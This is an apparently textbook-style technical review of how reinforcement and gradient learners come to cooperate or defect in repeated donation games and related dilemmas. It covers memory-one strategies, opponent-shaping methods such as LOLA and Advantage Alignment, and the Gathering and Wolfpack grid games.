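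A higher γ would not give either learner a reason to cooperate. There is only one state, so the targets for cooperating and defecting include the same future term, and the target for defecting is always higher by c. Geng and colleagues prove that mutual defection is the only true equilibrium here, at any exploration rate.

### Cooperation that comes from poor exploration

Learners without memory can still cooperate for long stretches. Suppose they explore with probability ε, which means that they choose between the two actions at random in that share of rounds. Geng and colleagues find that two identical learners can get stuck in apparent cooperation if

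ε < 1 − √(c/b)

With b = 3 and c = 1, the limit is about 0.42.

This happens because a learner updates the estimate for its preferred action far more often than the other estimate. While both learners cooperate, they rarely defect, so the estimate for defecting rises slowly. When it overtakes the estimate for cooperating, both switch to defecting and start getting 0. The estimate for defecting then falls quickly, because they update it in almost every round, while the estimate for cooperating barely changes. Cooperating soon has the higher estimate again, and both switch back. The pair therefore stays near the point where the two estimates are equal.

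According to Geng and colleagues' formula, the learners estimate a higher value for cooperating than for defecting about 97% of the time when ε is 0.1, and about 67% of the time when ε is 0.4. Above 0.42, they update the two estimates at similar enough rates for the advantage of defecting to show, and the tendency to favor cooperation disappears.

This is an artefact because defecting would have raised a learner's payoff by 1 in each of those rounds. The learners' estimates don't reflect this because their estimate for defecting comes largely from rounds in which both had switched. The model also contributes by giving the two learners identical estimates, which makes them switch together. In the worked example, A went back to cooperating alone and got a lower payoff as a result.

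Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) make a related objection in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. A learner without memory cannot base its next move on what its partner just did, so it cannot retaliate, and any cooperation it reaches lacks a credible deterrent against defection.

### One round of memory

Now let each learner remember both moves from the previous round. It has four possible states and chooses between two actions in each, which gives 16 strategies. Five of them matter most:

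| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only I cooperated | Only partner cooperated | Both defected | Stable when exploration is rare? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | always |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | if γ > c/b |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C | if γ > c/(b − c) |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | never |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | never |

A strategy is stable if two learners that both use it return to it after a small disturbance to their estimates. Geng and colleagues prove that a strategy is stable if the action it prescribes has the strictly higher return in every state when both learners follow it. In the donation game, this is the familiar condition that γΔV must exceed c where the strategy prescribes cooperation and be below c where it prescribes defection.

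**Grim trigger.** Suppose both have just cooperated. If the learner cooperates again, mutual cooperation continues, which from the next round on is worth (b − c)/(1 − γ). If it defects, both defect from then on and it gets 0. So ΔV is (b − c)/(1 − γ), and the test is

γ(b − c)/(1 − γ) > c, which simplifies to **γ > c/b**

In the other three states, the partner is about to defect and will defect again whatever the learner does. Donating would only reduce the learner's payoff by c, so defecting is the better choice. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/3, the same as for donors who keep changing partners and whose acts everyone sees.

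**Win-stay, lose-shift.** Write V for the value of continuing mutual cooperation, (b − c)/(1 − γ). After mutual cooperation, another donation keeps V. If the learner defects instead, the moves don't match, so both defect in the next round. Their moves then match, and both cooperate again. The deviation therefore leads to one round at 0 followed by V, which is worth γV. The difference is

ΔV = V − γV = b − c

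The deviator loses exactly one round of mutual cooperation, so the condition for cooperating becomes γ(b − c) > c, or **γ > c/(b − c)**. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/2. The same calculation applies after mutual defection, because the partner is about to cooperate. After a mismatch, the partner is about to defect, and defecting too is the quickest way back to mutual cooperation.

Win-stay, lose-shift has a higher threshold than grim trigger because it punishes a defection by taking away one round of cooperation rather than all future cooperation. If b is no more than twice c, losing one round is not enough to deter a defection, however patient the learner is.

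A tit-for-tat partner copies the learner's current move in the next round, whatever happened before. In every state, donating therefore loses the learner c now and gains it b one round later. Cooperating is better in every state if γb > c, including states where tit-for-tat prescribes defection, and defecting is better in every state if γb < c. A learner facing tit-for-tat therefore drifts to always cooperating or always defecting. Always cooperating isn't stable either, since a partner that cooperates regardless gives the learner no reason to donate.

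The result for tit-for-tat applies to learners that choose one move at a time. Geng and colleagues also simulated a population, with b = 5 and c = 1, whose members chose among 100 ready-made strategies that react only to the partner's last move. The population moved from always defecting to tit-for-tat, and then to a generous version that forgives about a quarter of defections. After that it cycled among several strategies, but cooperation stayed near 100%.

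### Why grim trigger is fragile

The thresholds above apply when learners hardly ever explore, and they shift when learners explore more. The table uses the formulas from Geng and colleagues with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Exploration rate ε | Grim trigger is stable for γ between | Win-stay, lose-shift is stable for γ above |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.33 and 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.34 and 0.995 | 0.51 |
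| 0.1 | 0.39 and 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 and 0.96 | 0.89 |

Above an exploration rate of about 0.23, no γ is high enough for win-stay, lose-shift.

Patience normally helps cooperation, but grim trigger has an upper limit on patience because of the states in which both learners are defecting. A partner that explores will sometimes cooperate by accident, and if the learner cooperates in the same round, mutual cooperation restarts. For a very patient learner, a small chance at that long run of rewards outweighs the loss of c, so it abandons grim trigger and starts cooperating where the strategy prescribes defection.

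Even within its stable range, grim trigger produces little cooperation between learners that keep exploring. A single accidental defection ends cooperation, which restarts only if both learners cooperate by accident in the same round. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, conclude that only win-stay, lose-shift supports cooperation robustly. This strategy recovers from one accidental defection in two rounds.

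### Reputation and a damaged environment

The same method applies when something other than the partner's memory makes cooperation worthwhile. When partners change and a new partner knows the learner's record with probability q, the condition is γq > c/b, as in the discussion of image scoring. In a simulation with 100 agents and q = 0.9, Geng and colleagues found that learners moved from always defecting to helping recipients in good standing. However, the simulation made the task easier by requiring agents to refuse anyone with a bad reputation, so they only had to learn how to treat everyone else.

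In another version, a donation gives the recipient b_A when the environment is in a productive state and a smaller benefit, b_B, when it is in a degraded one, at the same cost to the donor. The next round is productive if both learners cooperate and degraded if either defects. The learners see the current state but don't remember each other's moves.

Suppose both cooperate in both states. One defection saves c now and makes the next round a degraded one, after which the partner's donation is worth b_B where it would have been worth b_A. Mutual cooperation in that round then restores the environment. So ΔV is b_A − b_B, and cooperating is stable if

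**γ > c/(b_A − b_B)**

Geng and colleagues set b_A = 5, b_B = 2 and c = 1, which gives a threshold of 1/3. Learners that began by defecting learned to cooperate in both states. Unconditional cooperation fails in the ordinary repeated game but works here because a defection causes the damage even if the partner keeps cooperating. A strategy that cooperates only in the productive state has a lower threshold, c/b_A, but it resembles grim trigger and breaks down under exploration in a similar way.

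Larger groups weaken this effect. In a public goods version, the pool grows by a factor of r_A in the productive state and r_B in the degraded one, and each defector adds to the chance of damage. If everyone must cooperate to restore the environment, cooperation in both states is stable for groups smaller than r_A + γ(r_A − r_B), provided γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. The simulations used r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999, so cooperation is stable in groups of up to four. Learners cooperated in groups of three, and cooperation became less common as the groups grew.

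### How learners get out of defection

Always defecting is stable in the repeated game at every γ, so learners that start with this strategy could keep it. But in simulations by Geng and colleagues, with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, pairs that started out defecting in every state stopped always defecting because of chance variation in their experience, and went on to learn win-stay, lose-shift.

The learners play a batch of rounds, then update each estimate once with the average payoff over that batch. If both learners defect but explore with ε = 0.1, each cooperates by accident in 5% of rounds. With b = 3 and c = 1, an exploratory donation usually brings −1, but it brings 2 the one time in twenty that the partner also donates. When a batch contains a single donation, the average payoff from donating is therefore positive fairly often. When a batch contains 100 donations, the average is positive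 only if the partner also donates in at least 34 of those rounds, which practically never happens.

Large batches thus give accurate estimates, which keep the learner defecting. With small batches, luck occasionally raises the estimate for cooperating above the estimate for defecting. If both learners then cooperate, they learn what mutual cooperation is worth and can keep cooperating by playing win-stay, lose-shift. Geng and colleagues show that these fluctuations scale as 1/√B, where B is the batch size, so estimates from a batch of 64 are eight times as noisy as those from a batch of 4,096.

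Noise can also push learners out of cooperation, so it helps only if defection is easier to leave. Geng and colleagues tested batch size directly in a one-shot Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria even without memory. Learners escaped defection faster with smaller batches. Their formula for rare exploration predicts that the rate of switching falls exponentially with batch size. With their payoffs, the exponent for leaving cooperation is 64 times the exponent for leaving defection.

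Barfuss and Meylahn provide better evidence on the repeated game itself. They used a close relative of Q-learning that values the next state by the learner's average behaviour there, including exploration, whereas Q-learning values it by the best action. One of their two sets of payoffs is a donation game with b = 5c. When they removed the noise by calculating the average update exactly, at most 40–50% of random starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift. When they instead used batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, the share rose above 80%.

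This took on the order of 100,000 rounds. Learners that updated after every round needed about a million, which would take more than eleven days at one round per second. They also had lower learning and exploration rates, so batch size may not account for all of the difference.

Learners can also leave defection without any noise if their initial estimates are high enough. Bertrand and colleagues prove this for two copies of a Q-learner that share one table. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.6, and no exploration, it works like this:

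1. Both defect and get 0, so the estimate for defecting after mutual defection sinks towards 0. If the estimate for cooperating in that state started above 0, it eventually becomes the higher of the two, and both cooperate.
2. After mutual cooperation they still defect, so they alternate between getting 2 and getting 0. Counted from the round after mutual cooperation, this alternation is worth 1.875, and the estimate for defecting in that state approaches this value.
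3. If the estimate for cooperating there started between 1.875 and 5, it wins in the end. The learners now cooperate after mutual cooperation as well as after mutual defection, which is win-stay, lose-shift.

The upper limit of 5 is the true value of permanent cooperation. An estimate that starts below it rises with experience, so the learners keep cooperating. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection starts below 0, they never reach the alternation. Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to learners that explore, and find the same pattern in experiments with neural networks instead of tables.

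### When exploration never stops

In many simulations, including the main ones by Geng and colleagues, exploration fades over time and the learners' behavior stabilizes. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) argue in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* that an algorithm in real use would have to keep exploring, because demand and competitors change. Their argument is relevant to the dispute over collusion between pricing algorithms, where some economists attribute the apparent collusion to fading exploration.

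If the exploration and learning rates stay constant, two Q-learners never settle on a pair of strategies. Runs of good or bad luck keep changing which action each learner estimates to be better, so the two keep moving among the 256 possible pairs. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measure the share of time the learners spend in cooperative strategies.

They predict this share by asking which equilibrium is harder to leave. To leave one, a learner must reverse the order of its two estimates in at least one state, which is most likely where the gap between them is smallest. So they predict that cooperation dominates if the smallest gap is larger under win-stay, lose-shift than under always defecting.

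In the donation game the gap under always defecting is c in every state. Under win-stay, lose-shift with rare exploration, it is smallest after matching moves, where it equals γ(b − c) − c. Cooperation should therefore dominate if

γ(b − c) − c > c, or **γ > 2c/(b − c)**

This threshold is twice the one at which win-stay, lose-shift becomes stable. With b = 3 and c = 1 it equals 1, which no discounting learner's γ can exceed. At γ = 0.9, the gap is 0.8 under win-stay, lose-shift and 1 under always defecting. Cooperation is an equilibrium in this game for any γ above 1/2, but the rule predicts that learners which keep exploring will spend most of their time defecting. Cooperation has much better prospects with b = 5, where the threshold is 0.5 and the gap under win-stay, lose-shift at γ = 0.9 is 2.6. Constant exploration at ε = 0.1 raises the threshold to about 0.63.

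Meylahn and Schäfer tested the rule on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings. They started each combination from ten different sets of estimates and ran it for 200 million rounds. They scored the predictions with macro F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and gives equal weight to the two outcomes, here cooperation and defection. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5. Their headline result is a score of 0.85 to 0.95, but it depends on what counts as cooperation:

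| Outcome counted as cooperative | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Cooperative strategies take up more than half of the time spent in the five main strategies | 0.91–0.92 |
| Both defect in fewer than half of all rounds | about 0.95 |
| Both cooperate in at least half of all rounds | 0.6–0.7 |
| Both cooperate at least half as often as two win-stay, lose-shift players would | 0.7–0.9 |

The rule thus predicts very well when learners stop mostly defecting, but much less well when they mostly cooperate. Near the boundary, only one learner cooperates in many of the rounds, and each is the lone cooperator about equally often. The definition behind the 0.91–0.92 is also generous, because it counts as cooperative a strategy that cooperates only after mutual defection. Two players who use this strategy both cooperate in one round and both defect in the next.

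The rule accounts for how large a reversal the learners need, but it assumes that fluctuations, which also affect stability, are about equally strong in both equilibria. It also becomes less accurate as γ rises. Meylahn and Schäfer tested nothing above γ = 0.85, because at that value many runs already switched between strategies so slowly that an average over 200 million rounds could be misleading, and the noise in the estimates grows as γ approaches 1. Geng and colleagues used γ = 0.999, so the prediction remains untested for learners as patient as theirs.

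### How much depends on the designer

These results all come from very small games. With two actions and one round of memory, a learner has four states and eight estimates, and it updates each estimate often. Two rounds of memory allow 65,536 strategies. A seller that chooses among ten prices and remembers its own and one competitor's last price has 100 states and 1,000 estimates, and may never try most combinations often enough to learn from them. It is also harder to say which policies count as cooperating in such games, because no single action is the donation.

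Even in this small game, the payoffs and γ do not determine the outcome. When win-stay, lose-shift is stable, the same two learners may end up cooperating or defecting, depending on their initial estimates, their batch sizes, and whether exploration fades. These settings do not change what the agents are trying to maximise. A designer could choose them to produce cooperation, but might unintentionally get defection by choosing them for speed or accuracy.

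A designer can also change the update rule. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) has each learner update its estimates only after rounds in which all learners chose the same action. With b = 3 and c = 1, such a learner compares a payoff of 2 for cooperating with 0 for defecting, so it cooperates even without memory. In the paper's experiments on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, these learners cooperated, while ordinary independent Q-learners defected. But the rule works only if a learner's partners use it too. Against a partner that always defects, the learner loses 1 each time it donates, and it keeps donating because those rounds never change its estimates.

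## Learners that follow the gradient of their own payoff

Unlike Q-learners, which switch to whichever action has the highest estimate, many learners change their strategy gradually. At each step they find the direction of change that would raise their own payoff fastest. This direction is the *gradient*, and the learning rate sets how far they move along it. Two gradient learners in the repeated donation game normally end up defecting. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, by James Wolfe and Joshua Plotkin, explains how a large population of them can do better.

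### When it pays to cooperate more

The agents in this model react only to their partner's last move, so two numbers describe a strategy. The chance of cooperating is p after the partner cooperated and q after the partner defected. Always defecting is p = 0, q = 0, and always cooperating is p = 1, q = 1. Tit-for-tat is p = 1, q = 0, and generous tit-for-tat has a higher q. The difference r = p − q is the *degree of reciprocity*. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for both unconditional strategies.

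Each agent maximises its average payoff per round in an endless game, without discounting. If agent 1 cooperates in a share x₁ of the rounds and agent 2 in a share x₂, agent 1's average payoff is bx₂ − cx₁. Agent 2 cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection, and r₂ more often after a cooperation, so

x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁

If agent 1 cooperates in 10 more rounds out of every 100, agent 2 therefore cooperates in 10r₂ more. Each extra donation costs agent 1 c and brings back br₂. Cooperating more pays if br₂ − c is positive, or

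**r₂ > c/b**

If the agents discounted later rewards, the condition would be γr₂ > c/b, because the partner responds one round later. Against tit-for-tat this becomes γ > c/b, the same threshold that Geng and colleagues found for grim trigger between Q-learners.

The factor br₂ − c appears in both parts of the gradient. With the terms slightly rearranged, they are

slope in p₁ = (br₂ − c) × x₂ / (1 − r₁r₂)

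slope in q₁ = (br₂ − c) × (1 − x₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)

The slopes' signs depend only on the partner's degree of reciprocity, and the other terms affect only their size. An agent uses p after its partner cooperates and q after its partner defects, so p matters more against a partner that cooperates often and q matters more against one that defects often. The denominator is small when both agents are highly reciprocal, because one act of cooperation then affects both agents' choices for many rounds.

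If b = 1 and c = 1/2, the threshold is 0.5. The table shows the slopes for a learner with p = 0.6 and q = 0.2 against two partners.

| Partner | r | br − c | Share of rounds in which it cooperates | Slope in p | Slope in q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9, q = 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| p = 0.5, q = 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.30 | −0.07 | −0.16 |

The learner should cooperate more after either move against the first partner, and less against the second. In a population, it follows the average slope. If it meets both partners equally often, the average slope is 0.05 for p and 0.06 for q, so it raises both. If it meets the second partner twice as often as the first, the averages are 0.01 and −0.02, so it raises p and lowers q, which brings it closer to tit-for-tat.

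### Equal and unequal learning rates

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents with b = 1, c = 1/2 and random starting values of p and q. At every step, each agent played all the others and adjusted its p and q along the gradient of its own payoff. Both probabilities stayed between 0.001 and 0.999, so even the least cooperative agents occasionally cooperated. In one population every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, and in the other the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39 with the same average.

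The population with equal rates ended in permanent defection and payoffs close to 0. The population with varied rates approached generous tit-for-tat, with p at its maximum and q just below 0.5. This strategy earns 0.499 per round, compared with 0.4995 if everyone always cooperates.

In both populations, strategies are random at first and only about one partner in eight has an r above 0.5, so every agent initially gains by lowering both p and q. Fast learners soon reach the minimum q and lose much of their p on the way. A slow learner that started with high values of both has barely moved by then. By the time its q falls, most of its partners are defectors, so its p falls much more slowly. The slope in p is proportional to how often partners cooperate, which for a pure defector is about one round in a thousand. In a population of pure defectors, q falls 999 times as fast as p. The slow learner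 therefore loses its forgiveness (q) but keeps most of its reciprocity (p), and ends up close to tit-for-tat.

All the agents now have the minimum q and differ only in p. At this point the population with varied rates has a lower average p and more pure defectors than the population with equal rates, but its most reciprocal agents have a higher p than anyone in the other population, and they influence one another disproportionately. For a learner with r = 0.95, one partner with the same r pushes the learner's p up about 185 times as hard as one pure defector pushes it down.

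The most reciprocal agents thus raise each other's p. As their number grows, cooperating more begins to increase the payoffs of less reciprocal agents too, and eventually those of the defectors. When r is above 0.5, q also rises. By step 5,800, every agent had reached the maximum p, and the average q was 0.41.

The rise in q stops near 0.5, where r equals c/b and br − c is therefore 0. An agent surrounded by such partners gets the same payoff whatever it does. If q rises further, agents can gain by defecting against their forgiving partners. In the simulation, a few agents did so. The rest became slightly less forgiving in response, and all but one of the exploiters returned to the maximum p.

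To check when the outcome was decided, Wolfe and Plotkin switched the learning rates once every agent had reached the minimum q. A population that started with varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat after all its agents switched to the same, sufficiently low rate. A population that started with equal rates still ended in defection after switching to varied ones. Differences in learning speed therefore matter mainly early on, when they preserve highly reciprocal strategies.

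### What is proved

Wolfe and Plotkin prove that once every agent has the minimum q, a population with low enough values of p must end in permanent defection. The population with equal rates met this condition by step 1,900, so it is certain to end that way. They also prove a matching condition for reaching tit-for-tat, but it applies only if q is held at its minimum. Nothing holds q there in the full model, and the population with varied rates left the minimum before meeting the condition. Its path to generous tit-for-tat is therefore shown by simulation rather than proved.

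Another theorem shows that, among populations in which p is already at its maximum, there is no further pressure on q only when everyone plays generous tit-for-tat with r = c/b. A small disturbance can push agents away from this state. If all agents share a learning rate that is not too large and all shift to the same strategy with r below c/b, they provably never return to it. In 500 simulations with varied learning rates and random disturbances, every population regained the maximum p.

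Cooperation became more common as b/c rose, and more varied learning rates let populations cooperate at some lower values of b/c. With 10 agents the outcomes were mixed, but with 1,000 they were almost fully predictable from b/c and the variation in rates. Even with equal rates, a population avoided defection and came close to generous tit-for-tat when small random errors disturbed its updates, although a single pair of such learners still ended in defection.

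The agents are self-interested throughout and do not look ahead to how others will learn. However, they have an unrealistic amount of information, because each knows the exact gradient of its payoff against the whole population. The population also needs to start with some highly reciprocal strategies, because varied learning rates can preserve these strategies but not create them.

### Anticipating the partner's next step

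An ordinary gradient learner treats its partner's strategy as fixed, so it does not account for one of the main effects of its own reciprocity, the change in its partner's incentives. Agent 2's slopes contain the factor br₁ − c, which means that if agent 1 raises r₁ above c/b, agent 2 starts to gain by cooperating more. Researchers call methods that use this influence *opponent shaping*.

The best-known early method is LOLA, from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take one ordinary gradient step, and it maximises its own payoff after that step. Write V₁ and V₂ for the two agents' returns, θ₁ and θ₂ for the numbers that define their strategies, and δ and η for their step sizes. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ by δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁. LOLA adds

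δη × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The first bracket is how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's strategy changes. The second is how much a change in agent 1's strategy alters the direction of agent 2's next step. In the game with p and q, when both agents mostly defect, the added term pushes agent 1's p up and its q down, which moves agent 1 towards tit-for-tat.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a Prisoner's Dilemma that is the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, except that every payoff is lower by 2. Adding the 2 back gives these average payoffs, with the row agent's first:

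| | Ordinary learner | LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary learner** | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.46, 0.72 |
| **LOLA** | 0.72, 0.46 | 0.96, 0.96 |

Full cooperation would give each agent a payoff of 1. Switching to LOLA raises an agent's own payoff whichever method its partner uses, so a self-interested agent has reason to switch. But LOLA requires the partner's strategy parameters, payoffs and learning rule. It can estimate the parameters from the partner's moves, but this is less reliable. In one grid game, two agents collect coins of two colours, and each is harmed when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters and about 60% when they estimated them.

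LOLA is also inconsistent when two LOLA agents meet, because each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in turn.

### How attempts at exploitation can produce cooperation

Two agents that try to steer each other for private gain can still end up cooperating. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to *extortion*. An extortionate agent cooperates just often enough that its partner gains by cooperating more, and keeps the larger share of the benefits. An agent that observes an ordinary learner over many games learns to extort it. When two extortionate agents meet, each gives the other a reason to cooperate more, and both move towards full cooperation.

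Shaping agents reach cooperation only when their partners include both ordinary learners and other shaping agents. In a group of only shaping agents, no agent sees how an ordinary learner responds, and the group stays in mutual defection. In a mixed group, a shaping agent gets a higher payoff against ordinary learners by moving from defection to extortion, and a higher payoff against other shaping agents by moving from extortion to cooperation.

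This also explains when LOLA works. A LOLA agent models its partner as a learner that starts from the partner's actual strategy. If the agent looks only a few steps ahead, the modeled learner still resembles the real partner, which is itself trying to extort. After many steps, the modeled learner has become easy to extort, so both agents try to extort each other and both get low payoffs.

Shaping can therefore leave the partner worse off. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) found this in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, where they trained two copies of a small language model on a Prisoner's Dilemma. One copy, the shaper, updated its weights only after every five games, while its partner updated after each game. Two ordinary learners ended up with 1 each, the payoff for mutual defection. With a shaper, the total doubled, but the shaper got 3.96 and its partner 0.10. The partner could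 have secured at least 1 by always defecting, so its own learning had led it to a worse policy.

Garcia Segura and colleagues got mutual cooperation in a variant of this game, but only after changing the shaper's payoffs to make mutual cooperation its best outcome. In a Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already best for each agent, the shaper led its partner to mutual cooperation without a change in payoffs.

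### Shaping without reading the partner's parameters

LOLA is impractical for language models, because its computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, use a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turned out for an agent than the agent's average behaviour in that situation. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment adds

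βγ × A₂ × (discounted sum of the agent's own recent advantages)

where A₂ is the action's advantage for the partner and β sets the weight of the added term. Say a donation has an advantage of −1 for the donor and 3 for the partner, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the donor's only earlier advantage was 1, one step ago, the added term is 0.9 × 3 × 0.9 = 2.43. The total is 1.43, so training reinforces the donation. If the earlier advantage was −1, the total is −3.43 and training discourages it. The agent learns to help the partner after things have gone well for itself, and to withhold help after they have gone badly.

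In three two-player dilemmas, models trained this way achieved higher joint payoffs than ordinary training did, and greedy agents failed to exploit them. Although A₂ appears in the update, the method comes from maximising the agent's own return, assuming that the partner tends to choose whatever is best for itself.

Ordinary training may be enough to produce cooperation if the partners are varied. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained models that could remember a whole 100-round game. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy. It wasn't told which kind of partner it faced, so it had to work this out during play and adapt. An agent that adapts within a game can be extorted by one that has learned to exploit this adaptation, which leads to the same shift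 from mutual extortion to cooperation. The agents learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but they learned to defect when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies or revealed the partner's identity.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DUOS, a system that automates the design of the learning rule. DUOS trains a neural network to determine how an agent should change its strategy after each match. The resulting rule had the highest average score in a tournament against established shaping methods, some of which had access to their opponents' policies or parameters.

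The methods differ in the information they require and in what they maximise. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues developed COALA-PG, and Garcia Segura and colleagues developed ShapeLLM.

| Method | Access to the partner | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Parameters or an estimate of them, payoffs and learning rule | Own return after the partner's next step |
| COALA-PG | Observed behaviour over many games | Own return over many games |
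| ShapeLLM | Moves in earlier games | Own return over several games |
| Advantage Alignment | Rewards during training, none afterwards | Own return |
| Varied partners | Moves in the current game | Own return |
| DUOS | Both agents' policies during training, only moves afterwards | Own return, but the pair's average when training against itself |

DUOS is the only method here that is not purely self-interested. In use, the agent sees only its own payoffs, but its learning rule was trained partly on a shared objective. Games against itself make up 40% of the initial training, and in these Lee and colleagues score the learning rule by the average payoff of both agents, which favours rules that cooperate with their own copies.

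A more radical proposal keeps the agent's own reward as the objective but changes how the agent reasons about its choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions along with everyone else's. Such an agent can treat its own decision as evidence about what a similar agent will do. In a one-shot donation game against an exact copy, it expects b − c if it donates and 0 if it does not, so it donates. Standard game theory rejects this reasoning because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's choice. The paper presents a mathematical framework and proofs about idealised agents, but no trained agents.

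### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, start from an agent that cannot see its partner's rewards or policy. It does see the partner's moves, and it learns to predict how the partner will respond to each of its own actions. It then estimates the partner's payoff by asking what it would get itself if the two swapped places:

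cooperative value = own Q-value + α × own Q-value with the places swapped

Their Prisoner's Dilemma pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 to a lone defector while the cooperator gets 0. This is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus 1 for everyone. Ignoring later rounds and setting α = 1, the values are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
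| **Cooperate** | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| **Defect** | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Cooperating has the higher value in both columns, so the agent cooperates even with a partner that always defects. This holds whenever α is above c/b, the same threshold as for an agent whose designer includes the other player's payoff in its objective. Against an agent using PPO, a standard learning algorithm, an agent with only this cooperative policy averaged 0.7 and the PPO agent 3.7.

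To prevent this, the agent also learns a hostile policy, which subtracts the swapped term instead of adding it. The agent keeps a running total of how far the partner's moves fall short of what it would expect from a cooperative partner. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then returns to cooperating. This gives a self-interested partner a reason to cooperate, since defecting now can lose it several rounds of cooperation later.

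Two PPO agents playing each other earned a combined 2 per round. When a PPO agent faced the switching agent, the combined payoff was 5.99 out of a possible 6, even when both agents were learning from scratch. A total that high requires almost constant mutual cooperation, so each agent must have earned about 3.

Unlike the PPO agent, the switching agent is not self-interested, although it observes only its own reward. Its cooperative policy adds an estimate of the partner's payoff to its objective, and its hostile policy counts the partner's loss as a gain. The switching agent still earns more than a PPO agent does against another PPO agent, so a self-interested owner could have good reason to use it. The swapped estimate requires both agents to have the same actions and to rank outcomes in roughly the same way, though the method also worked when their payoffs differed in size. Morri and colleagues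 limit the method to two players, where the agent always knows whom to punish.

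## Gathering and Wolfpack: two agents in a grid world

In the donation game, cooperating is a single action, and an agent only has to learn whether to choose it. Few real dilemmas work this way. A fisher who wants to spare the stock has to decide where to sail, what to catch and when to turn back, and none of these steps is cooperative on its own. Leibo and colleagues built two simple video games in which agents likewise have to learn how to cooperate or defect while still learning which earns more reward.

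Cooperation is also a matter of degree in these games, since an agent can attack its rival twice in an episode or two hundred times. Each agent sees part of the map and can react to what the other is starting to do, whereas players of a one-shot game must choose without knowing what the other will do.

### The games and the learners

In Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1, and a new one grows in its place after a set number of steps. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Hits earn no reward, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition. Frequent firing counts as defecting, and leaving the rival alone counts as cooperating.

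In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a set distance, called the capture radius, receives a reward. The reward is larger if both wolves are there, to reflect the risk that a lone wolf loses the carcass to scavengers. Hunting together counts as cooperating, and hunting alone counts as defecting.

The agents are independent learners, each with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values. A table like the one in the repeated donation game would be far too large, because each agent's input is now a picture of the squares up to 15 ahead and 10 to either side. From this picture, the network estimates a Q-value for each of eight actions: moving in any of four directions, turning left or right, firing, and standing still. By default, the network has two hidden layers of 32 units, and γ is 0.99. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and agents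 in Gathering trained for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes. Exploration fell from 100% of actions to 10%.

These networks have no memory, so an agent chooses each action based only on its current view. It cannot retaliate for an earlier attack, as an agent playing tit-for-tat or grim trigger would.

### How to find a payoff table inside a game

Gathering and Wolfpack are *Markov games*, in which the agents' joint actions determine the rewards and the next state. Leibo and colleagues define a *sequential social dilemma* as a Markov game together with two sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting, that share no policies. R, P, S and T are the agents' discounted returns from a given starting state. Each agent gets R when both policies are cooperative and P when both are defecting. In a mixed pair, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. The game is a sequential social dilemma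 if, from some states, these returns satisfy the inequalities that define a dilemma in a payoff table.

Since cooperation is a matter of degree, someone has to decide which policies go into which set. One way is to set two cut-offs on a measure such as the firing rate, and leave out the policies in between. In their experiments, Leibo and colleagues sorted policies by the conditions that had produced them:

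1. They trained agents under many combinations of apple regrowth time and removal time.
2. They labelled policies from plentiful maps with short removals as cooperative, and policies from scarce maps with long removals as defecting.
3. They drew policies from the two sets, had them play an episode, and entered the rewards in the matching cells of a two-by-two table.
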